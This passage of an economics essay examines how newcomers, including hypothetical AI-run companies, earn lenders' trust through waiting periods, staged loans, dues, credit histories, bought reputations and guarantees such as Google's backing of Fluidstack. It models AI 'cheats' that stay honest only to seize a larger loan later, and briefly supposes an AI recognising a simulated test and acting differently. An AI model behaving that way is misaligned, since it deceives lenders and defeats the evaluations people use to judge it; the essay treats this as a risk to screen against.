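The test must be much longer for a more patient cheat. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting stops paying only at *T* = 230. The size of the prize has less effect. Raising the later prize tenfold, to $1 billion, lengthens the first cheat's test from 22 periods to 44.

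AIs may differ in how patient they are. One that could be stored for decades and run again might care little about delay, while one that its developer is about to replace might have no time to wait. Thinking faster doesn't make the large loan come any sooner, so it would shorten the test only if it made the AI less patient per calendar day. A bank that can't tell how patient a newcomer is has to make all newcomers, including honest ones, wait long enough to guard against the most patient cheat it seriously fears.

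The bank can shorten the test by auditing more closely. Suppose each period brings a 5% chance that an audit exposes the more patient cheat and leaves it with nothing. Multiplying the cheat's discount factor by its chance of escaping exposure gives 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, so waiting stops being worthwhile at 38 periods instead of 230. An audit that reliably revealed an AI's intentions could shorten the test far more.

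The example also leaves out what the cheat earns by trading honestly while it waits. If the first cheat, with a discount factor of 0.9, makes $1 million a period, then waiting *T* periods is worth 10 + 90 × 0.9^*T* million dollars. That is always more than $10 million, so no trial, however long, would make it cheat early.

But honest profits can also remove the reason to cheat. Suppose larger loans raise the cheat's profits to more than $10 million a period. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying honest forever is worth more than $100 million, so the cheat has no reason to take the larger prize either. With a discount factor of 0.99, profits of just over $1 million a period would be enough to keep it honest. Patience makes a determined cheat harder to expose, but it also gives more newcomers a reason to stay honest.

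### Starting small

A bank can lend a newcomer a little at first and gradually raise the amount, rather than making them wait for one large loan. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled partners who don't know whether they can trust each other and who jointly decide how much to put at stake over time. In Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), good partners can always end up cooperating, however pessimistic they are at first, if they start small enough. Suspicion alone therefore need not permanently exclude an honest newcomer.

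But if the stakes rise too quickly, a cheat will wait for them to get larger. Hua (2024), in *Essays on Reputation Dynamics in Agency Relationships*, worked out the limit in a chapter written with Watson. A principal, such as an investor, chooses the size of each project, and an agent either cooperates or betrays the principal and ends the relationship. At each moment the stakes grow just fast enough that the next agent about to cheat doesn't care whether it does so now or slightly later. When the parties can adjust the stakes very often, the growth rate is

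discount rate − 1/*x*

where *x* is how many periods' worth of honest profit the agent could take by cheating.

Suppose an agent could take 30 periods' profit by cheating. If it discounts the future at 10% a period, the stakes can grow by about 6.7% a period and double in about 10 periods. At a discount rate of 5%, they can grow by only 1.7% a period and take about 42 periods to double. At 3%, the agent never cheats, because honest profits forever are worth about 33 periods' profit, more than the 30 it could take. These numbers are only illustrations, but a little more patience can greatly slow the growth of trust, and still more can make cheating unprofitable.

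Hua's equations also give the starting size. If *q* is the share of agents who would never cheat, *i* the principal's discount rate and *c* the principal's loss from a betrayal, counted in periods of normal profit, the first project should be

*q*^(1 + *i* × *c*)

of full size. With a third of agents trustworthy and a discount rate of 10%, the relationship starts at about 30% of full size if a betrayal costs one period's profit, but at about 4% if it costs 20. A deal that could do serious harm therefore has further to climb.

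How quickly trust builds also depends on whether the parties can stick to a schedule. In the best outcomes in Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, cheats reveal themselves quickly, unlike in the 1999 model, where the outcome had to survive renegotiation. This suggests that a lender that can commit to a schedule may learn sooner whom to trust.

Evidence from real lending is mixed. Hua found in US Small Business Administration data that repeat borrowers defaulted less often, as the theory predicts. This may be because better borrowers are more likely to come back. But first-time borrowers got larger loans than repeat borrowers, so lenders don't always start small with newcomers.

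In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) tested in a laboratory how large the first of two steps in building trust should be. Each student played two games with an anonymous partner and then moved on to another partner. In each game, a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The total stakes were fixed, but the split between the two games varied. Pairs earned the most when roughly a third of the stakes came first. If the stakes in the first game were too small, players gave up almost nothing by being generous, so their generosity was a poor guide to what they would do in the second. Players who could choose the split tended to move towards the best one, and they earned more with it than players who were assigned the same split by a computer.

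If the stakes can only double at each step, going from a $10,000 trial to the battery company's $200 million loan takes 15 steps. That is 3.7 years at 90 days a step, or 15 years at a year a step. If the stakes can grow tenfold at each step, the company needs only five steps, or 450 days at 90 days each. Experiments with students playing for tokens don't show how fast a bank should raise a credit limit. But extra copies can't do these steps in parallel, as they could with the 299 orders, because the bank has to see the result of one step before it allows the next.

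### Why newcomers pay dues

All this assumes that a cheat can't start again under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, looked at the early internet, where changing identity took a few keystrokes. One of their examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out and expelled her, she joined others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. An identity that takes almost no effort to create or abandon is a *cheap identity*.

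In their model, players meet at random and can see what every name has done before. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. When names are permanent, nearly everyone cooperates, because other players punish anyone who cheated in the last round. But if players can change names freely, a cheater who is treated like any honest newcomer can get 2 every round by taking a new name each time, while honest players get 1.

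The remedy is to make newcomers *pay dues*. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway because they want a good name. A newcomer who is cheated loses 1 instead of gaining 1, a difference of 2, while cheating an honest partner gains only 1 more than cooperating. If established players cheat newcomers roughly half the time, someone who cheats and returns under a new name loses, on average, the extra 1 gained by cheating.

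Honest newcomers face these dues too. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one that imposes dues on every newcomer. Waiving dues after any round in which nobody cheated would rarely help, because in a large population somebody almost always slips. If the players abolished dues altogether, a cheat could start afresh without penalty and would have no reason to protect a good name. The waste in their model is modest, at about 5% of what full cooperation would produce if players stay for ten rounds on average.

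But dues don't have to take time. Friedman and Resnick note that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and that in online trades of cards for the game Magic, a trader without a reputation has to send a card first. They also find that such payments waste less than starting newcomers on low-stakes deals, because a payment transfers value to someone else, while a small deal creates less value than a larger one would. So an AI company could pay some of its dues quickly by accepting worse terms.

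An entry fee could replace dues, but a rich newcomer might not mind losing it. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money is worth a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones, so a fee high enough to keep the wealthy honest drives out the poor. A well-funded AI company would be like the wealthy players, and a fee high enough to deter it from discarding its name might drive out most ordinary newcomers.

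Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which each person can get only one name in a given market. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying, and cryptography prevents it from learning which name the person uses. Anyone without such a name is suspect, so honest newcomers who have one no longer need to accept poor treatment while they build a reputation. The intermediary could use official documents to identify people, but before it could identify AI systems, somebody would have to decide whether two copies of a model are one applicant or two.

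### Human attention and fixed waiting periods

Before the battery company gets a loan, an analyst at the bank has to review its file. Suppose each review takes 20 hours. If 299 companies apply, the reviews take 5,980 hours, or about three years for one analyst and five weeks for thirty. Paying for more analysts can therefore shorten the queue. An AI borrower can also help by writing a clear file and answering questions immediately, but it can't make the analyst read faster.

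Extra staff don't help where one group has to make every decision. If a bank's credit committee meets once a month and must approve all fifteen steps to a $200 million loan, the steps will take about fifteen months even if the bank learns the result of each one immediately. The committee could remove most of this delay by letting an AI make the smaller decisions, but then the bank would have to trust that AI, perhaps before it had a track record of its own.

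Rules can make a newcomer wait even when nobody doubts its ability. If a buyer requires three years of audited accounts, a firm founded last month won't qualify this year, however well it does. Some credit-scoring systems also require a credit file to be a minimum age. An AI can't make its company older by being more intelligent or running more copies of itself, and spending money helps only if the AI can buy a firm that already qualifies or persuade someone to make an exception.

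Still, people wrote these rules and can change them, sometimes in an afternoon. They often chose the period for one of the other reasons, such as to see how a firm copes with a bad year. If a better test appears, the old rule may stay in force for a while, but a private lender has a reason to drop the rule once rivals profit from the borrowers it rejects. Laws may take longer to change.

The table takes the point of view of an AI company trying to build its own record.

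| Cause of delay | Faster thinking | More copies | More money | What else shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes needed | Only where the AI's own work is the slow part | Yes, if deals can run side by side and don't all fail together | Yes, by paying for more trial deals | Protections that let the counterparty accept a higher risk |
| Wait for each outcome | Only where the AI's own work is the slow part | No | Rarely | Early signs of trouble, such as a missed monthly payment |
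| Deliberate waiting to screen out cheats | No, unless it makes a cheat less patient | No, because each step depends on the last | Partly, through worse terms or an entry fee | Audits that could expose a cheat, and names that nobody can replace |
| Human attention | Slightly, through clearer files and quicker answers | Slightly, for the same reason | Yes, if it pays for more reviewers | Letting an AI do the review |
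| Fixed minimum periods | No | No | Only by buying a firm that qualifies or obtaining an exception | Changing the rule |

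## What credit histories show about time

Credit histories are good for measuring how long trust takes to earn, because lenders record when each loan began and whether the borrower repaid it. In the United States, a person with no credit file can get a credit score in six months. Borrowing on good terms usually takes longer, and how much longer depends partly on who else is applying for loans.

### Six months to a first score

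When someone takes out a credit card, the lender usually reports the opening date, limit, balance and payments to companies called credit bureaus (FICO, 2023). FICO sells the scores that American lenders use most, which are three-digit numbers that predict how likely a person is to repay. According to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, to get a score, a person's credit file needs at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported in the past six months. A single card can meet both conditions (myFICO, *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?*).

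A longer credit history helps a borrower's FICO score, but paying on time counts for more. For the general population, the length of the history makes up about 15% of the score, and the payment record makes up 35%. Someone who has paid every bill for two years can therefore score higher than someone with a twenty-year file and several recent missed payments.

FICO chose the six-month minimum. It argues that looser rules would make scores less reliable and lead some people to take out loans they couldn't repay. Its competitor VantageScore, which the three big credit bureaus own, needs only one active account of any age, according to the loan-comparison site Fiona. Each company has a commercial reason to defend its own rule. But a new borrower may have a VantageScore before they have a FICO score, so at least part of the wait depends on which scoring rule is used.

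*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) gives the latest official count of American adults without credit scores. It estimates that in December 2020, 7.0 million adults (2.7%) had no credit file and about 25 million (9.8%) had a file that a standard commercial model couldn't score. It also corrects the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's earlier estimate of adults with no file in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. The old sample left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of these people had no scores, so the correction lowered the 2010 share of adults without a score only slightly, from 19.3% to 18.5%.

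The unscored files fall into two groups. In 2020, 3.9% of adults had files with too little history, and 5.9% had files that had gone stale because no lender had reported recent activity. Even an old file therefore needs recent activity to be scored.

These figures concern people. A personal credit score helps someone get a credit card or a mortgage, but it wouldn't get the battery company its $200 million. Evidence about what happens between a borrower's first loan and its tenth is more useful for the company's case.

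### When a good name becomes worth protecting

Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, modelled borrowers who look alike to lenders. Some can run only a safe project, some only a risky one, and some can choose between them. Lenders can't see which project a borrower runs, only whether the borrower repays. A risky project often succeeds, so lenders learn little from one repaid loan. But a borrower who defaults gets no more credit, so each round of loans removes some of the risky borrowers, and lenders charge the remaining borrowers less.

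The interesting borrowers are those who can choose between a safe project and a risky one. In an invented example, every loan is $100 and lenders need to get $100 back on average. The safe project always returns $110. The risky one returns $124 four times in five and otherwise nothing, so it loses money on average, returning $99.20. Of the new borrowers, 70% can run only the safe project, 30% can run only the risky one, and a handful can choose.

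If *s* is the share of safe borrowers, *b* the share of risky ones and *p* the chance that a risky project succeeds, a borrower who has repaid every earlier loan must promise lenders this much on loan number *t*:

$100 × (*s* + *b* × *p*^(*t* − 1)) / (*s* + *b* × *p*^*t*)

The top line shows how many borrowers still have clean records, and the bottom line shows how many will repay this time. On the first loan, the borrower promises to repay $106.38. A borrower who can choose between projects would keep $3.62 from the safe one but an average of $14.10 from the risky one, because the lender bears most of the loss if it fails. The risky project therefore earns the borrower an average of $10.48 more today, but it carries a one-in-five chance of losing all future profits from borrowing.

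The table compares the two amounts for a borrower who values a dollar of profit one loan later at 85 cents and expects to keep borrowing indefinitely.

| Loan | Interest rate | Average extra profit from gambling now | Average future profit that gambling costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.4% | $10.48 | $8.64 | Gamble |
| 3rd | 4.5% | $10.10 | $9.31 | Gamble |
| 5th | 3.1% | $9.82 | $9.95 | Play safe |
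| 11th | 0.9% | $9.38 | $10.95 | Play safe |

The borrower gambles on its first four loans and, if it survives them, plays safe from the fifth. It has a 41% chance of getting that far. It switches because falling interest rates have made its good name valuable enough to protect, not because its character has changed. In models like Kreps and Wilson's, the cheat does the reverse, behaving well early and badly near the end. Diamond gets a different result because he assumes that lenders can't see what borrowers do with the money. If they could, a single risky choice would reveal the borrower's type, and it could never build a good name later.

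The wait in this model depends on what share of the other borrowers are risky. If none were, lenders would charge no interest from the start, and the same borrower would choose a safe project on its first loan. If risky borrowers made up more than about 45% of the pool, lenders would have to charge over 10% on the first loan. Safe projects couldn't pay that, so nobody would lend, and even an honest newcomer could never begin a record.

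Profitability matters too. If the safe project returned $112 instead of $110, the borrower would have more to lose and would choose it from the first loan. Here ability shortens the wait, contrary to the trust argument. A very capable AI company with very profitable honest work would have less reason to gamble with its lenders' money. It would still pay 6.4% at first, because lenders couldn't tell it from other borrowers. If it could abandon a bad record by setting up a new company, which the model rules out, it would have less reason to be careful.

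In the model, when lending happens at all, newcomers get the full loan on the first day but pay higher interest because their record is short. An extra six percentage points would matter little to a company that expects to double in size every year. The result depends partly on fixing the size of every loan, so the model can't show whether a real bank would offer a small loan first.

A good record also does not guarantee good conduct forever. Asano (2016) extended the model in *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets* and found that the discipline reputation imposes on borrowers can collapse when interest rates fall over time and borrowers can pledge more of their returns to lenders.

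### From bank loans to bonds

In *Monitoring and Reputation* (Diamond 1991), a bank can also pay to monitor a borrower, and with some probability it catches anyone choosing the risky project. New borrowers typically start with a monitored bank loan. If they build a good record, they can later sell bonds directly to investors, who look only at public information.

Monitoring works best on borrowers with middling credit ratings. Borrowers with excellent ratings don't need it because they already have a reputation to protect. Those with very poor ratings have little to lose if a bank catches them, so monitoring doesn't improve their behaviour. It only helps the bank turn some of them away, which may not be worth the cost. When interest rates are high or future profits look poor, a good reputation is worth less, and some highly rated borrowers go back to borrowing from banks.

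For a newcomer, this means that close supervision may be the most useful thing a bank can offer. A lender that could inspect each payment as an AI-run company made it might lend before the company had much of a record. But the bank would have to recognise risky choices, which could be difficult if the company traded in ways that no loan officer understood.

### What banks learn from one loan to the next

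Studies of small firms have found that long relationships with banks help borrowers, but the findings differ on how. Petersen and Rajan (1994), in *The Benefits of Lending Relationships*, used a survey of small American firms and found that close ties with a lender mainly made credit easier to get and had a smaller effect on its price. Firms that borrowed from several lenders paid more for credit and got less of it. Berger and Udell (1995), in *Lines of Credit and Relationship Lending in Small Firm Finance*, found clearer benefits in loan terms. Borrowers with longer banking relationships tended to pay lower interest rates and were less likely to have to pledge collateral.

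The choice of loans may explain some of the difference. Berger and Udell looked only at lines of credit, which let a firm borrow repeatedly up to a limit, because they expected the relationship to matter most there. Later studies mostly agree that relationships help some small firms get credit, but disagree about how they affect interest rates and collateral. If Petersen and Rajan are right, a newcomer's main problem is that it can't borrow enough, and offering a higher interest rate won't fully solve that. For an AI company trying to grow quickly, this would be a bigger problem than the extra interest in Diamond's model.

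A new firm also needs a lender willing to make the first loan. A bank that lends cheaply to an unproven firm hopes to earn the money back later, but a competitor may take the customer once the firm has proved itself. Petersen and Rajan (1994), in *The Effect of Credit Market Competition on Lending Relationships*, found that lenders were more willing to finance firms short of credit where few lenders competed. Competition among lenders can therefore make a newcomer's first loan harder to get.

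All these comparisons share a problem with the evidence on the Vietnamese firms' customers: old relationships may look good only because bad borrowers have left. Botsch and Vanasco (2019), in *Learning by lending*, avoided much of this problem. They studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together, usually to large companies, from 1986 to 2003. They measured each borrower's quality using information that no bank could have had at the time: how the borrower's shares reacted when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and its worst credit rating between 2004 and 2010. They then removed the part of this measure that the terms of the borrower's first loan already reflected. If banks learned nothing after that loan, the remainder should not have predicted the price of later loans.

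How well a firm did in 2008 predicted its loan terms, and more strongly with each further loan. Firms that did well paid less as they went on borrowing, while weaker ones paid the same or slightly more and had smaller credit lines. The comparison was between borrowers with equally long records, so the pattern is less likely to be the result of bad borrowers dropping out. However, the firms that did well in 2008 may have differed from the rest in some way that banks could see by other means.

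Botsch and Vanasco measured a borrower's history by its number of previous loans instead of by years, and their result held when they controlled for the calendar date. They counted loans from the whole market, not just from one bank. This suggests that trust can transfer between lenders more easily than Granovetter's ranking of sources would imply, at least where other lenders can see a loan's terms and repayment. But a company can't usually take out ten large loans in a year, so building a credit history may still take years.

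These were large borrowers, many of which published accounts every quarter, yet banks still learned something from lending to them that they hadn't known at the first loan. This suggests that excellent accounts and a very good presentation may not fully make up for a newcomer's lack of a borrowing history.

### Waiting periods set by regulators

Regulators of American share markets have set waiting periods that companies could not shorten through good conduct. A company selling new shares normally has to write a full prospectus, but a shorter form, S-3, lets an established company refer investors to reports it has already filed. In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shortened the wait to use this form by two years, cutting the required reporting history from 36 months to 12. Companies without that history could still sell shares using the longer form, so even the original rule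 only made fundraising slower and more expensive.

A private company can go public without the scrutiny of an ordinary share offering by merging with a public company that has little or no business of its own, a deal called a *reverse merger*. In 2011, after a series of accounting scandals, the SEC approved rules that required these companies to trade elsewhere for a year and file audited accounts for a full financial year before joining a major exchange. The exchanges exempted companies that raised at least $40 million in a public offering underwritten by an investment bank. The underwriter examined the company and risked its own money and reputation on the sale, and the exchanges accepted this instead of the year of trading.

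Rules like these would apply to an AI-run company as they do to any other. They would delay some ways of raising money by about a year, though a company with a willing underwriter might avoid the delay.

### How far data can replace waiting

Lenders have been learning about borrowers faster for a long time. Before the American Civil War, banks printed their own paper money, and people accepted a new bank's notes only at a discount. According to *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* (Gorton, 1996), the discount shrank as the bank showed that it could redeem its notes. The discount also encouraged people to bring notes back for redemption, so the newest banks faced the most frequent tests. The telegraph and the railway helped people judge new banks more precisely.

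In *Does Distance Still Matter?*, Petersen and Rajan found a similar change among small American firms in the twentieth century. The firms were borrowing from lenders further away and dealing with them less personally. Petersen and Rajan suspected that this was because credit records had become better, more timely and easier for banks to process.

Some data can help predict default without any borrowing history. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that sent out goods before customers paid. They recorded traces customers left on the website, such as device type, email provider, time of day and typing errors in the email address. Given one customer who defaulted and one who didn't, a model using these traces identified the defaulter 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a credit bureau score, 73.6% for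 both together and 50% for guessing.

So a few seconds on a website were about as informative as a credit file. But the shop could interpret those seconds only because it had already seen thousands of other customers pay or default. A lender can judge a newcomer without waiting for it to build a credit history if the lender has records of whether many similar borrowers repaid. No lender has such records for AI-run companies yet.

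These traces would also be a poor test of a clever borrower that knew they affected its credit. The customers in the study presumably didn't know, but an AI that did could choose an expensive phone, shop at noon and type without mistakes. A repaid loan is harder to fake, because the borrower has to hand over the money.

*Cash-flow underwriting* is more demanding. With the applicant's permission, the lender reads the transactions in their bank account to see what comes in, what goes out and how often the balance runs low. The nurse with fifteen years of punctual rent and no credit file would do well. A young AI-run company with thousands of sales a week might too, since it could show a lender a full year of trading before it had borrowed anything. The bank statements are still a history, but one that begins with the company's first sale rather than its first loan.

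A lender can learn only so much about how borrowers will behave in a bad year by collecting more data from a good one. Suppose it has records of ten million transactions by AI-run firms, all from eighteen months of rapid growth. The records show how quickly the firms pay when customers are plentiful, but not which firms would sell equipment to repay a loan if half their customers disappeared, or which would move their remaining cash elsewhere. The lender could simulate a recession and watch what the AI running a firm did, but the AI might recognise the simulation and act differently.

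Botsch and Vanasco's result weakens this objection. The loans they studied ended in 2003, but what the banks had learned by then helped to predict how borrowers would do in 2008. Banks had evidently learned something from ordinary lending about how a firm would cope in a crisis, though not everything. Those firms were also run by people, whom bankers had long experience of judging.

### How an AI-run borrower would differ

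A company that let an AI make its decisions would have a credit file in the company's name, and lenders would learn from its repayments as they do with any other company. It would have two particular difficulties.

Dishonest borrowers can delay credit for honest firms. If AI makes it cheap to start companies, it makes it cheap for fraudsters too, and lenders may at first be unable to tell them from honest firms. In Diamond's model, such a mix of borrowers leads to high interest rates and a longer wait for good credit, or to no lending at all. Honest firms and banks would both gain a great deal from a test that identified the honest firms, so both have a reason to develop one quickly.

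Upgrades could also make a credit history less useful. Botsch and Vanasco found that what banks had learned about a firm was less informative if the firm later changed its chief executive, apparently because the banks had been learning partly about the person in charge. Companies might keep a chief executive for years, but a company run by AI may want to replace its model every few months, especially during a takeoff. If lenders treated each new model as a new chief executive, some of the company's record would lose its value at every upgrade. The company would have to choose between a better model and better credit terms, and during a fast takeoff the better model would probably be worth more.

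Lenders might recover some of that lost time if many firms used the same model, because each new applicant could benefit from the others' records. But since copies of one model may fail together, lenders might cap their total lending to these firms, which would restrict credit even to those with perfect records.

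## Borrowing a reputation that already exists

So far, every newcomer that had to wait was building a record alone. But the battery company's engineers could go back to the bank with someone it already trusts. The trust argument's fourth premise is that an AI can't do this. There is strong evidence against that premise, at least when the people behind the AI are willing to share the proceeds.

### Four ways to borrow

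A large carmaker that likes the new batteries could lend its reputation through an *endorsement*, announcing that it has tested the cells and plans to buy them. It could offer *employment or affiliation*, taking the engineers on as a division or letting them sell under its brand. Or it could give the bank a *guarantee*, promising to repay the loan if the engineers don't. If the cells catch fire, the carmaker loses some credibility if it endorsed them, angers its own customers if it employed the engineers, and pays the bank if it guaranteed the loan.

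The engineers could also do without the carmaker and *purchase* an old battery maker, along with its name and thirty years of accounts. The seller then takes the money and leaves, so the people who earned the reputation lose nothing if the new owners ruin it. (Bought reviews and false identities are a different matter, because nobody trusted has agreed to lend anything.)

These arrangements can be made quickly. Szilard needed only Einstein's signature. The important questions are how much such help benefits a newcomer and what the lender wants in return.

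### What a well-known partner is worth

Investors in a young biotechnology firm can't easily judge its science or its short record. They look instead for cues they can understand, according to Toby Stuart, whose work Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* describes. Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels tested the idea in 1999 on a large sample of venture-backed biotechnology firms. Those with prominent alliance partners and corporate shareholders went public sooner, and at higher valuations, than those without. Prominent partners presumably choose promising firms, so some of the gap would exist without any endorsement, but Stuart and his co-authors attribute much of the benefit to the partner's status passing to the firm. If they are right, a newcomer can save calendar time through an endorsement, contrary to the trust argument.

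A good way round the selection problem is to ask founders about the offers they turned down, because comparing offers made to the same company removes the differences between companies. *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) surveyed companies connected with an entrepreneurship course at MIT and found 51 that had received several offers for their first professional round of funding, 148 offers in all. Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from an investor with a high reputation, and those investors got their shares at a discount of 10% to 14%. Only 43% of the companies took the offer that valued them most highly. Among the rest, the highest valuation was on average a third above the one they accepted.

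MBA Depot's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, a short notice of the study of the same title, gives the example of a software company with four offers of roughly $8 million in cash. Two offers valued the company at $10 million before the investment, one at $12.5 million and one at $20 million. The company chose the $12.5 million offer, so its owners sold about 39% of the company when they could have sold about 29% for the same money.

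If Hsu had looked only at accepted offers, he would have found the opposite pattern, with experienced investors apparently paying more, probably because they back better companies. The survey is also limited because it covers a boom, when investors were competing for deals, and because Hsu can't separate the value of an investor's name from the value of its help in finding customers and managers. Borrowing a name also took time. The average company in the wider survey first raised money from professional investors 14 months after it was founded, though it presumably spent some of that time making something worth funding.

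The clearest evidence on speed comes from much smaller deals. oDesk was an online market where firms hired remote workers, many of them in other countries, and could read ratings from earlier employers, which novices didn't have. Within a few years, the site had more than 1,100 agencies, typically founded by workers with good records who then brought in people they knew. One agency, qCode, had 17 members, nearly all of whom lived in the same city and had attended the same Siberian university.

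In *Landing the first job*, Stanton and Thomas (2016) studied what these agencies did for beginners. A 2014 version of the paper estimates that novices in agencies were at least 75% more likely to find any work than similar novices outside them, and that their first hourly pay was 20% higher. The agencies may simply have picked better people, which employers were partly relying on them to do. But some workers who joined an agency partway through their careers asked for higher wages as soon as its name appeared on their profiles, and still became more likely to be hired. Their skills can hardly have changed that day, so employers must have been reacting to the name.

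Agency members' advantage faded as independent workers earned records of their own. Good feedback raised the hourly pay of independent workers by 10% and that of agency members by only 3%, and the two groups' pay converged among experienced workers with similar scores. Agency membership therefore gave new workers much of the benefit of a good record from the first day. Agencies were also most common in the work employers found hardest to judge, supplying 49% of new workers in technical jobs such as programming but only 18% in jobs such as data entry.

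People sometimes extend trust this quickly without any named sponsor. A surgeon and an anaesthetist may meet for the first time an hour before an operation, and neither asks for references. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues argue in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (1996) that members of temporary groups have to judge quickly whom to trust, using whatever information they have. Much of that information is the other person's role. The anaesthetist's role inspires trust because a medical school, a licensing body and a hospital have all vouched for whoever fills it, so the role is also a kind of affiliation. The paper proposes a concept based on earlier research and doesn't measure how often swift trust is justified. An AI doesn't yet have a role with such backing, but an employer can give it one, much as a hospital does for a newly hired doctor.

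### Buying a name

An AI company with enough money can buy an established business instead of asking for an endorsement. If it buys a pump manufacturer founded in 1990, its next loan application will include more than three decades of accounts, which meets the fixed minimum periods. Whether customers and lenders keep trusting the manufacturer depends partly on whether they notice the sale.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their past performance, and customers who can't see when a name changes hands. In this model, names are always traded. If nobody sold them, every good name would belong to the firm that had earned it, and customers would pay extra for it. A newcomer would then gain by secretly buying a good name from a retiring owner, and the owner would gain by selling.

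Good firms can't be the only buyers of good names. If they were, customers would be so confident in any good name that they would blame a failure on bad luck. A bad firm could then profit from buying a name too, and would have more reason to buy one than a good firm, which can soon earn its own.

Customers who can't tell an earned good name from a bought one pay a price based on the average of the two. As an invented example, suppose good work is worth $100 to a customer and bad work is worth nothing. Firms that earned their good names succeed 90% of the time, and firms that secretly bought one succeed 60% of the time. If a third of good names have been bought, a customer can expect success 80% of the time and will pay $80. An honest firm that earned its name then loses $10 on every job because other firms sold theirs. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*,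 call this loss dilution. In their model, the firm gets the money back when it retires and sells its own name, but it would rather have had it earlier, so the trade in names leaves it worse off.

A secret buyer can't rely on the name indefinitely, because the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, as Tadelis (2001) found in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*. Trade in names may not stop dishonest firms from cheating near the end, even though a firm that can sell its name has a reason to protect it to the last day. Filipovich (2000) examined several economies with a finite number of generations and imperfectly informed buyers, and found that trade in names didn't improve matters there and could make them worse.

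Many sales are public, and an AI company's purchase of a famous manufacturer would be in the news. Two models suggest that the name could keep its value even though everybody would know that the people who earned it had gone. In *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2007), customers see the change of owner and may leave, but good new owners buy from good old ones and keep the most valuable customers. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) also finds that customers can go on trusting a name after seeing it sold.

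Deb argues that a name is worth more to an owner who can keep it good. Suppose a good name costs $1 million and one bad job makes it worthless. A competent firm that works hard and succeeds nine times in ten will get back $900,000 on average when it sells the name. An incompetent firm always fails, so it loses the whole million. Customers who see that a firm has paid for a good name can therefore infer that it is more likely to be competent. An earlier version of the model, in Deb's *Essays in Economic Theory* (2008), opens with the example of Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker that bought IBM's personal computer business for $1.75 billion in December 2004. American customers kept buying ThinkPad laptops, though few of them knew Lenovo.

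In some of Deb's equilibria, both competent and incompetent firms buy expensive names, but only incompetent firms use cheap ones. Customers then treat a new name as a bad sign. If well-funded AI companies routinely bought established firms, customers might become warier of an honest AI company that started under its own name.

The price of a name is a poor safeguard against a thief, though. The firms in these models can do bad work, but they can't steal a customer's $100 million. A buyer planning such a theft could outbid every honest firm, because it wouldn't care what the name was worth afterwards. A lender also has reason to discount a purchased record. Botsch and Vanasco found that banks' knowledge of a firm became less informative after a change of chief executive, and the effect should be stronger when the owner, the managers and the method of making decisions all change at once.

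### Google and Fluidstack

The trust argument implies that a newcomer can't get lenders to finance a data centre built for it alone. In 2025, Fluidstack, a British start-up that runs large computing clusters for AI, wanted data centres of this kind. The landlords were bitcoin-mining companies that already had sites and electricity but needed to borrow, and their lenders would depend on Fluidstack's rent for ten years or more.

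Google offered to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack didn't pay. The first agreement, with the bitcoin miner TeraWulf, came on 14 August, according to Coinspeaker's *TeraWulf Stock Surges 38% After Landing $3.7B Google-Backed AI Infrastructure Deal* (2025). The parties enlarged it four days later, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025), by Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley. Weiss (2025) described a similar deal in September with another miner, Cipher Mining. Trade The News reported a third site on 28 October in *TeraWulf and Fluidstack form 25-year HPC joint venture* (2025).

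| Announced in 2025 | Landlord and site | Value of the contract | Google's guarantee | Guarantee as a share of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | TeraWulf, New York State | $3.7 billion over 10 years | $1.8 billion | 49% |
| 18 August (new total for the same site) | TeraWulf, New York State | $6.7 billion over 10 years | $3.2 billion | 48% |
| 25 September | Cipher Mining, Texas | $3 billion over 10 years | $1.4 billion | 47% |
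| 28 October | Joint venture of TeraWulf and Fluidstack, Texas | $9.5 billion over 25 years | $1.3 billion | 14% |

Google's total commitment rose from $1.8 billion to $5.9 billion within 75 days. The dates show how quickly later deals followed the first one, but not how long Google took to decide on Fluidstack, which could have been much longer than 75 days.

Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf on the financing, says that the guarantee in New York supports debt for the project and that Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf. In the Cipher deal, Google received 5.4% of the company. So the landlords gave up the shares, even though it was their tenant's reputation that needed support. This makes sense if a bank would lend against the tenant's promise only with the guarantee. BitcoinMiningStock, a site that follows these companies, also argues that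 Google's backing made it easier for TeraWulf to raise money.

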